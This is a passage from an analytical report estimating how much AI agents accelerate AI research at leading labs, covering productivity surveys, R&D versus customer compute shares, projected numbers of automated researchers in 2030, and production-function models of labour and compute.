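This result barely depends on how easily code can replace a researcher's other work, such as thinking and writing. If code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers who code faster spend the time they save on other work. They must therefore code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and their total output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2, they spend 83% of their time coding and need to code only 4.8 times as fast, and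 their total output rises 2.91-fold.

Kwa is more worried about the code itself, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code per task. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, its real increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code they would not have bothered with before, or code more because it has become fun.

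Wordier code probably explains little of the recent increase in code per person, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025. Code per person was then 2.5 times the old level, and it rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Help with other work would add to that uplift. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

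Anthropic also tested Claude on choosing what to do next, a part of research that counting lines of code does not measure. It took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude for the next step without showing it what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgment than researchers. But every model was tested on the same moments, so the rise is good evidence that Claude improved.

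In another project, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

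OpenAI measures how many research tasks its agents finish without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finish 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of the checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

These percentages track progress better than they measure uplift. If all research consisted of such tasks, and failed attempts took none of people's time, an agent that completed 46% of them would leave people with 54% of the work and let them produce 1.85 times as much. Real research also includes much longer tasks, and people must find and repair the failures, but an agent that fails to finish a task may still save someone hours. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up by less than its measures of code and experiments,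 because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

### Reports from researchers and controlled trials

The largest estimates come from polls of staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In October, staff voting by emoji reaction in informal Slack polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the October result as very loose evidence.

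Greenblatt did not believe the earlier figure of 4. In April he guessed that AI helped Anthropic as much as if everyone there worked 1.55 times as fast, and he thought well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic had also estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it then observed, or roughly 40 on its poll's scale. By October the poll figure was only 12, yet progress had already roughly doubled. If AI was the main cause, Anthropic's estimate of the uplift needed was much too high.

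Much of the confusion comes from the question. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on important work that would have taken her 60 hours without AI. She spends the other 10 hours making charts and tools that would have taken 200 hours without AI, and that she would never have made otherwise. She has done 260 hours' worth of tasks in 40 hours, so she can truthfully report working 6.5 times as fast. But she has produced only 1.5 times as much important work as she would have in 40 hours without AI, plus some useful charts and tools.

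METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and tried to separate AI's effect on the speed of their work from its effect on the work's value. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed, and between 1.4 and 2 on three questions about value. Most respondents did not work at leading AI companies, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may overrepresent enthusiasts. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

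People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence of its effect in late 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The survey's small sample and the framing of its questions weakened the evidence further.

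A new trial of the same kind would be hard to run because developers no longer want to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead compared two models. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

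The pilot avoids the main weakness of the surveys because everyone did the same task, so nobody could appear faster by switching to easier work. It is good evidence that newer models help people noticeably more than models released months earlier, but it does not measure the total benefit of AI, since both groups had access to AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, because an agent can time the script after each change and see at once whether it helped.

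| Measure | Period | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, from the AECI | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9× | Pace of capability gains, with the earlier pace |
| Anthropic, code | Second quarter of 2026 | 8× | Lines of code per engineer, with 2024 |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code | Second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5× | Research output, with and without coding agents |
| Anthropic, staff poll | March 2026 | 4× | Perceived output, with and without AI |
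| Anthropic, Slack polls | October 2026 | 12× | Perceived speed, with and without AI |
| METR, survey | Early 2026 | 1.4× to 2× | Perceived value of work, with and without AI |
| METR, pilot trial | November 2026 | 1.8× | Speed on one task, with a newer and an older model |

Apart from the polls at Anthropic, estimates of total uplift range from about 1.5 to 3. These are less than the 3.8 that a speedup of 1.9 requires, and much less than Cotra's 10. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because most of these estimates date from the first half of 2026 and the models improved afterwards. Anthropic may also have accelerated by giving its researchers more compute.

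### Compute as part of the explanation

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. If AI doubles the number of ideas they can test, more chips become more useful too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the rest of its R&D compute.

His estimate starts from Greenblatt's formula. If AI multiplies research labour by K, and the company multiplies its R&D compute by K too, then

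$$K^{0.55}\times K^{0.45}=K.$$

Measured in logarithms, labour contributes 55% of this gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies these shares to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI therefore explains 44% of the acceleration, compute 36% and other causes 20%.

Some of METR's interviews support him. One Anthropic researcher was limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by writing code. Another described people trying ten ideas at once to see which worked. METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is true because Anthropic can buy or reassign more chips. If so, the forecast isn't evidence that compute has stopped mattering.

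The split relies on an assumption about what a sensible company would do, rather than on a record of what Anthropic did. In particular, it assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last. In practice, a company that wants chips quickly may have to pay more for them or take them away from customers. If R&D compute rises only by K to the power e, AI's share of the combined gain is

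$$\frac{0.55}{0.55+0.45e}.$$

With e = 1 the share is 55%, and with e = 0.3 it is 80%. Tadepalli calculates that e would be as low as 0.3 only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. He finds the second possibility implausible because how to divide compute is one of the decisions AI companies think about most.

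AI's share would also be higher if labour mattered more than the formula assumes. For the share to reach 80%, labour's exponent would have to be about 0.9. But Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which suggests that labour matters less than the formula assumes. If companies spend on each in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent is below 0.55.

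A greater difficulty is that Anthropic's R&D compute was already growing before October 2025, so only growth beyond that trend can help explain an acceleration. With an overall speedup of 1.9 and METR's 80%, K has to be about 2.1, meaning Anthropic would have needed about 2.1 times the R&D compute that its old trend would have supplied. If that trend was a tripling every year, its R&D compute would have had to rise about sixfold in one year. Anthropic could have done this by shifting chips from other uses, but no published figure shows that it did.

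If it did, the other measurements are more consistent with each other. A labour uplift of 2.1 is within the range of most direct estimates, while 3.8 and 10 are above it. This supports Tadepalli only modestly, because the direct estimates are rough and mostly older.

Tadepalli and METR may agree about what happened. If Anthropic bought the additional compute only because AI had made it worth buying, it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole gain, and Tadepalli suspects that METR did so. How the gain is split between AI and additional compute matters when compute becomes scarce. If Tadepalli's split is right and Anthropic had been unable to expand its R&D compute beyond the old trend, AI would have sped up its progress by a factor of only about 1.3 or 1.4.

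## How AI developers divide their compute

A developer can expand its R&D compute without buying chips by moving some from serving customers to R&D. How much this would soften a slowdown in compute growth depends on the share of the developer's compute that already goes to R&D. Final training runs, experiments and models that work as researchers all use chips that could otherwise serve customers, the only use that directly earns money. Estimates usually count producing training data and training unreleased models as part of experiments.

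Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one of the biggest unknowns about self-improving AI is how developers split R&D spending among people, data, experiments and inference. The available estimates come from leaked accounts, stock market filings and a few unusually open projects.

### Final runs and everything before them

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using press reports of figures OpenAI had shown investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings actual research spending to $2 billion and total R&D spending, including training, to $5 billion.

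It then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range gives a cost of about $390 million. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute. The estimate is rough because the investor figures included projections for the last quarter of 2024. But even if GPT-4.5 was at the top of every range and cost $1.2 billion, final runs used only about a quarter of R&D compute.

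Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the cost of the models the companies released. They converted training compute into dollars with the formula

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second}\times\text{utilization}\times 3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour},$$

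where utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. With a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 25% utilization and a price of $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million.

Final training runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. A company behind the frontier can copy what works, so it should need fewer experiments, but three companies are too few to show whether this is true.

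These are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If chip utilization in experiments were half that in final runs, the 10% of spending that OpenAI devoted to final runs would account for 18% of the operations its R&D chips performed.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI used 8.34 million chip-hours to build Olmo 3, a family of language models. Final training runs took 1.49 million of those hours. The other 82% went to development, including failed runs and tests of different data and settings. The total excludes 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the team used to generate training data.

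Development took only about half of the compute in the team's earlier accounting, which focused on pretraining. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the stages that now follow pretraining, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining but more than 91% for every later stage of training. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found that final models took an even smaller share of the compute for Moshi, a model for spoken conversation. They took less than 4%, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14%.

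Older estimates gave final runs a much larger share of compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put the total compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2, so the final run took nearly half. The newer figures suggest that a chip shortage would mainly affect experiments. A developer could also keep enlarging its final runs for a while with no new chips. Raising their share of R&D compute from 10% to 30% would triple their compute, which equals about nine months of growth at 4.5-fold a year, but would leave 22% less for everything else in R&D. If progress in algorithms depends on experiments, it would slow.

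### The share that goes to customers

The developers used less of their compute to serve customers than for R&D in 2024 and 2025, although the share used to serve customers varied widely. The table combines the estimates for OpenAI with Epoch AI's breakdown for three other companies. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are somewhat speculative. The shares for final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai cover slightly different periods from the spending figures.

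| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference for customers | R&D share of the two | Final runs' share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Unknown |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

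The share of compute used to serve customers has probably grown since then. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. OpenAI's president later put its 2026 compute budget at $50 billion, three times that of 2025, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. If both figures are right, R&D made up slightly more than half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025.

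Anthropic's accounts also suggest that an even split of compute between R&D and customers is a reasonable guess for a leading developer in 2026. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). In 2025, inference cost Anthropic about 60 cents for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, it would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the whole compute bill, so inference must have become cheaper relative to revenue. At half that rate, or 30 cents per dollar, it would still have taken about 55% of the bill.

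### Models that work as researchers

The fastest-growing use of compute is running models to do research work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported in July that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, but it was at most 1%, since the later share cannot exceed 100%. A starting share of 0.1% would mean that coding inference used 10% of research compute by July, and a starting share of 0.01% would mean that it used 1%.

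Over the same six months, the number of tokens that agents used inside OpenAI grew only about 22-fold. Some of the difference may be due to researchers, whose use of agents grew faster than other teams' did. Researchers may also have switched to models that need more compute per token.

Spending per researcher shows that the growth continued after July. OpenAI found that in mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices it charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day, which is at most a fourfold increase in about three months. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 of inference over a year of 250 working days.

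The agents mostly do the practical parts of research. In January, they used most of their tokens on code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown markedly, but high-level planning was still a very small part of their work.

Even at $2,400 a day, these agents probably use only a small part of OpenAI's R&D compute. Suppose the company has 2,000 researchers and heavy users raise the average to $5,000 a day. Their agents would then cost $2.5 billion a year at list prices, or $1.25 billion if running the models costs OpenAI half the list price. That is 5% of $25 billion, which is half of the planned compute budget for 2026. After a few more fourfold increases, the agents would compete directly with experiments for chips.

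### A one-time buffer against a slowdown

If the supply of new chips slows, a developer can keep its R&D compute growing for a time by giving research a larger share of the chips it has. Suppose R&D uses 50% of a fixed stock and the company raises this to 75%. Its R&D compute grows 1.5 times. The time in which ordinary growth would have brought the same gain is

$$T=\frac{\ln(\text{new share}/\text{old share})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth})}.$$

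Compute has grown by an average of 3.3-fold a year worldwide since 2022. At that rate, the shift replaces 0.34 years of growth (*T*), or about four months. Epoch AI's newer estimate, that the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, raises *T* to slightly more than five months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts growth in Anthropic's compute spending at 4-fold a year, which lowers *T* to three and a half months.

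| R&D share of a fixed stock | Gain in R&D compute | Growth replaced at 3.3-fold a year | At 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1.2× | 1.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 50% to 75% | 1.5× | 4.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 50% to 90% | 1.8× | 5.9 months | 7.7 months |
| 50% to 100% | 2× | 7.0 months | 9.1 months |

The buffer would last somewhat longer than the table suggests, because total compute would still grow during a slowdown. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, the company could keep R&D compute growing 3.3-fold a year for about six months by gradually raising R&D's share from 50% to 75%. After that, R&D would keep its 75% share, but its compute could grow only as fast as the total.

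Forecasts for automated AI research differ by years or decades, so a buffer of a few months will rarely decide whether automation comes before the slowdown takes effect. It could if a company were already close to automating its research. The shift can also free a great deal of hardware at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives OpenAI's computing capacity as 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Shifting a quarter of the later capacity would free about 0.5 gigawatts, almost as much as the company's total a year earlier.

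Developers can probably move chips from one use to another easily. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, its researchers moved most of the affected computing power to other models within a week. Chips that serve customers can also do much of the work of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many long practice answers, because this is technically the same work as answering customers. Writing these answers took 87% of the energy in the training stages specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model.

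### What the lost customers would cost

Revenue sets a much tighter limit. Anthropic has committed to paying cloud companies billions of dollars for compute, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If it served fewer customers, it would still owe the money.

Suppose half of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Moving half of those chips to R&D would have added $2.2 billion worth of R&D compute. If revenue had fallen in proportion to the chips serving customers, Anthropic would have lost $8.1 billion in revenue, and what remained would not have covered its compute bill. At those figures, a company would do better to buy or rent more chips unless their price more than triples. Moving a large share of chips from customers to R&D therefore makes sense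 only if more chips are nearly impossible to get, or if research has become valuable enough for investors to cover the losses.

The first chips a company moves would cost it much less than this average, because it could start by limiting free use, dropping its least profitable customers or raising prices. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes demand as growing faster than capacity, so higher prices might free chips with little loss of revenue. But customers who find the service worse or more expensive can go to a competitor, leaving the company with less revenue to pay for future chips.

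Serving models more efficiently avoids this conflict. OpenAI reduced the cost of serving its models by 20%, partly because GPT‑5.6 Sol rewrote the low-level code that runs on its chips. If half of a company's chips serve customers, a 20% saving frees a tenth of all its chips. Moving all of those to research would raise the R&D share from 50% to 60%, equivalent to about two months of growth at the 3.3-fold rate. A company can make further savings as its methods improve, but when customers are waiting for capacity, it also has good reason to sell them the freed capacity.

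Automated researchers could lead developers to give R&D a larger share of their compute by making each chip used there more valuable. In explaining Anthropic's acceleration, Tadepalli assumes that the company has already given its researchers more compute because they became more productive. If AI could do all of the research, a developer might accept a large loss of revenue to get a better model sooner. Even then, raising R&D's share of a fixed stock of compute from 50% to 90% would add only as much R&D compute as about six months of growth at the 3.3-fold annual rate.

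## How many automated researchers the compute of 2030 could run

A company that has trained an AI researcher can run many copies of it on the same chips, because training takes vastly more compute than one copy needs to do its work. The number of copies is

$$N=\frac{F}{c\,v},$$

where F is the FLOP per second that the chips can deliver for inference, c is the FLOP needed to produce one token, and v is the number of tokens per second that one researcher's work requires.

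### The calculation

Epoch AI's projection of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run in 2030 gives a starting value for F. Chips that could finish that run in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months, deliver 2 × 10²² FLOP per second, about as much as 50 million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

The second term, c, is about twice the model's number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for a given token), because the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each of them per token. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters. A model in 2030 might have 1 trillion or 10 trillion.

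Epoch AI estimates the third term, v, in two ways. The first uses the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. The second uses the number of tokens a model spends on a task, since a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or about 28 to 280 tokens for each second of the person's time.

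In a favourable case, the model has 10¹² active parameters and needs 10 tokens a second. Each copy then uses 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, and the chips can run a billion copies. In a cautious case, with 10¹³ parameters and 100 tokens a second, each copy uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the chips can run 10 million. If each copy used 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the estimate for a human brain, the chips would run 20 million.

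Two factors greatly reduce these numbers. First, chips work less efficiently in inference than in training, because they have to fetch the model's parameters and the preceding text from memory for every token. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed in inference, and the table uses 15%. Second, the company running the automated researchers needs most of its chips for customers, experiments and training. The table gives the researchers 6% of the chips, a share taken from the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*.

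| | Favourable case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, at the speed they reach in training | 1 billion | 10 million |
| All chips, at 15% of peak speed | 375 million | 3.75 million |
| 6% of the chips, at 15% of peak speed | 22.5 million | 225,000 |

The number of automated researchers could be lower than in the cautious case. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would produce a model with 4 × 10¹³ parameters, and the last figure would fall to about 55,000. Developers can avoid this by training a smaller model on more data. If the company owns more chips than its largest training run uses, every figure in the table rises in proportion.

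### Published estimates

Eth and Davidson of Forethought wrote in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected this to rise to many millions of copies within a few years. In 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated millions, according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

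Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers in 2025, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only work that AI could already do. Epoch inferred from OpenAI's chips and message traffic that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is enough to represent the thoughts of 80 million people over an eight-hour day, but at the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's tasks, it is enough for only 2.4 million to 24 million workdays.

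The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, instead assumes that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work. On that assumption, all of Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 could have done the work of 8 million people at any moment. Epoch AI's estimate implies about 2.4 times as much work per chip when both estimates count eight-hour days.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which underlies *AI 2027*, predicts fewer but much faster workers. It projects that a leading company will run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. Dean calculates these numbers from how quickly chips can read from memory, but the figure for early 2027 looks too high by the formula above. With the 10 trillion parameters he assumes, running 300,000 copies would require 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second from each H100-equivalent, which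 is three and a half times an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision. Chips could manage this only with much lower precision and almost no idle time.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, supposes that 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second in September 2026, and that their number grows as fast as the world's computing capacity, 3.3-fold a year. By September 2030 there would be about 1.2 million. His starting number is an illustration, but OpenAI envisions hundreds of thousands of automated research interns, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*.

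| Estimate | Chips counted | Workers | Tokens per second, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, 2025 | Enough to train a frontier model | Hundreds of thousands | A few million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | 7 million | 220 million |
| Dean, early 2027 | 6% of a leading company's | 300,000 | 69 million |
| Dean, late 2027 | 6% of a leading company's | 600,000 | 258 million |
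| Lermen, 2030 | Not specified | 1.2 million | 1.2 billion |
| Favourable case, 2030 | 6% of about 50 million H100s | 22.5 million | 225 million |
| Cautious case, 2030 | 6% of about 50 million H100s | 225,000 | 22.5 million |

Headcount alone can be a misleading measure of output. Dean's late-2027 workforce is less than a tenth the size of Epoch AI's but produces slightly more text, because each of his workers thinks about 50 times as fast as a person.

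### Why research grows more slowly than the workforce

Popular AI points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) that the figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI measures how long the agents ran, not how many experiments succeeded or how much the models improved.

Adding researchers speeds up progress less than proportionally, partly because they duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden represent this duplication with an exponent of 0.6 on research effort, so a company with a thousand times as many researchers, and a thousand times as many experiments for them to run, would progress only about 63 times as fast.

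Even that may be too generous for very large workforces, because the formula has no upper limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use at any given time. For example, a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of the available effort and the amount that current tools can divide up and coordinate.

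Trammell, who heads economic research at Epoch AI, expects automation to raise this limit considerably at first, because copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without any training. The later effect depends on how quickly coordination tools improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the usual forecasts of accelerating progress are unaffected. If they improve more slowly, progress may accelerate less or settle at a faster but steady rate. Nobody has measured which is more likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much each group achieves in a fixed time.

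A company can avoid some of the duplication by running fewer copies at higher speed. A single researcher who thinks ten times as fast can use each result to choose the next step, whereas ten researchers working in parallel have to start before they know one another's results. But the same chips produce fewer tokens in total when they run copies faster. Dean calculates that 1,000 specialised chips of 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The second arrangement is 30 times as fast but produces only a fifteenth as many tokens.

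If research output rises in proportion to speed but with the 0.6 power of the number of copies, the larger group produces only about 30% more than the smaller one. Dean's compromise for early 2027, which comes to 75,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on the same chips, produces about 1.8 times as much as the larger group. The best workforce is therefore much smaller than the largest possible one, but its advantage shrinks if fast researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

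Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. Even if the correlation between copies' errors in judging how promising an idea is were only 0.1, the average estimate of a million copies would be only about as accurate as that of ten independent judges. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones by training copies differently, but he considers the lack of diversity a severe limitation today.

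### What an automated researcher would cost

The same formula gives the cost of an automated researcher. If H100s run at 15% of their peak speed, one copy needs about 13 of them in the cautious case, while a single H100 can run 7.5 copies in the favourable case. At $2 an hour per H100, an hour of research costs about $27 in the cautious case and 27 cents in the favourable one. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* gives the cost of a human software engineer as about $120 an hour.

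Ord nevertheless found signs in December 2025 that AI was becoming expensive on its longest tasks. He used a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grew with the money spent per task. Models cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work replaced at their most economical, but much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of 1.5 hours. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and probably too high.

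The LessWrong essay *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…* uses more of METR's data and reaches the opposite conclusion. When models succeed at tasks near their 50% time horizon, they cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share has not risen as models have improved. The essay attributes the disagreement to Ord's method, which divides the spending limit needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. The limit has to be high enough to cover much longer tasks, because some of the successes that raise a model's horizon come from those tasks. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10.

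The essay's method is better for judging the cost of successful work. The essay also finds that time horizons would still have doubled about every three months if companies had spent at most 1/32 of the human cost on each task. But companies also pay for failed attempts, which become more common as tasks get longer.

*On Economics of A(S)I Agents* assumes that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each hour of a task. Its chance of finishing then halves each time the task gets longer by one time horizon, so the cost of a success rises exponentially with the task's length, while a person's cost rises only in proportion to it. If each attempt costs 3% as much as a person, the AI is cheaper on tasks up to about five times its time horizon. If a person must also check every attempt, and checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, the limit falls to just over twice the horizon, and most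 of the money is spent on checking. The essay also considers a more optimistic assumption about failures, but the cost of a success still rises faster than a person's.

The first AI able to do all the research might also need far more tokens than either case assumes. Eth and Davidson say such an AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Ord points out in Forethought's essay on inference that if developers improve a model by using 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies.

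Such a model would probably be too expensive to fully automate research at first. At 10 tokens a second and $10 per million tokens, an AI that needed 1,000 seconds for each second of human thought would cost $360 for an hour of human work, three times as much as Ord's engineer. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of running models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the AI would become cheaper than the engineer within ten months, but making up for the thousandfold reduction in the number of researchers would take five years.

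### What would be scarce in 2030

Davidson and Houlden assume a 900-fold increase in research labour, which would give a company with 2,000 researchers the work of 1.8 million people. The favourable case supplies more than 12 times that much labour, while the cautious case supplies an eighth of it, or about three-eighths if copies work 24 hours a day. In the cautious case, the company would have to make up the rest by diverting chips from serving customers or running experiments.

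A leading company would have good reason to keep chips for experiments. Dean expects such a company to raise the share of its compute used for experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, but the share used to run AI researchers only from 1% to 6%. He doesn't expect the second share to go higher, because labour would already be abundant and more researchers would leave too little compute for experiments. If experiments used 35% of the chips in 2030, each automated researcher would have about 78 H100s to experiment with in the cautious case and less than one in the favourable case. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in 2025. If 35% of those had been used for experiments, each of 2,000 human researchers would have had about 190.

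Human attention would be even scarcer if people had to review the work. Lermen calculates that his 10,000 agents would already write about 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read if they did nothing else. By 2030 the ratio would be about a million to one.

A shortage of workers is therefore likely only if the first automated researchers are extremely inefficient. If each needed 10,000 tokens a second instead of 100, the company could run only 2,250 copies in the cautious case, hardly more than the human staff they replaced. Otherwise, the company would have more researchers than it could supply with experiments, and it would gain more from choosing experiments better than from running more copies.

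## Whether more research labour can replace experiment compute

A company with many automated researchers but little compute for experiments would want to replace some of that compute with research labour. Its researchers could look for an experiment that answers the same question but uses less compute, stop a failing run early, or work out in advance that a test will teach them nothing. The more experiments this work can replace, the better automation can make up for slower growth in computing power.

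### How a shortage of compute can cap research

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. A common choice is the function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which one input is equally easy to exchange for the other whatever the mix. For AI research it is

$$R=\left[\alpha L^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{1}{\sigma},$$

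where R is research effort, L is research labour, C is experiment compute, α is the weight of labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. All three quantities equal 1 at today's levels.

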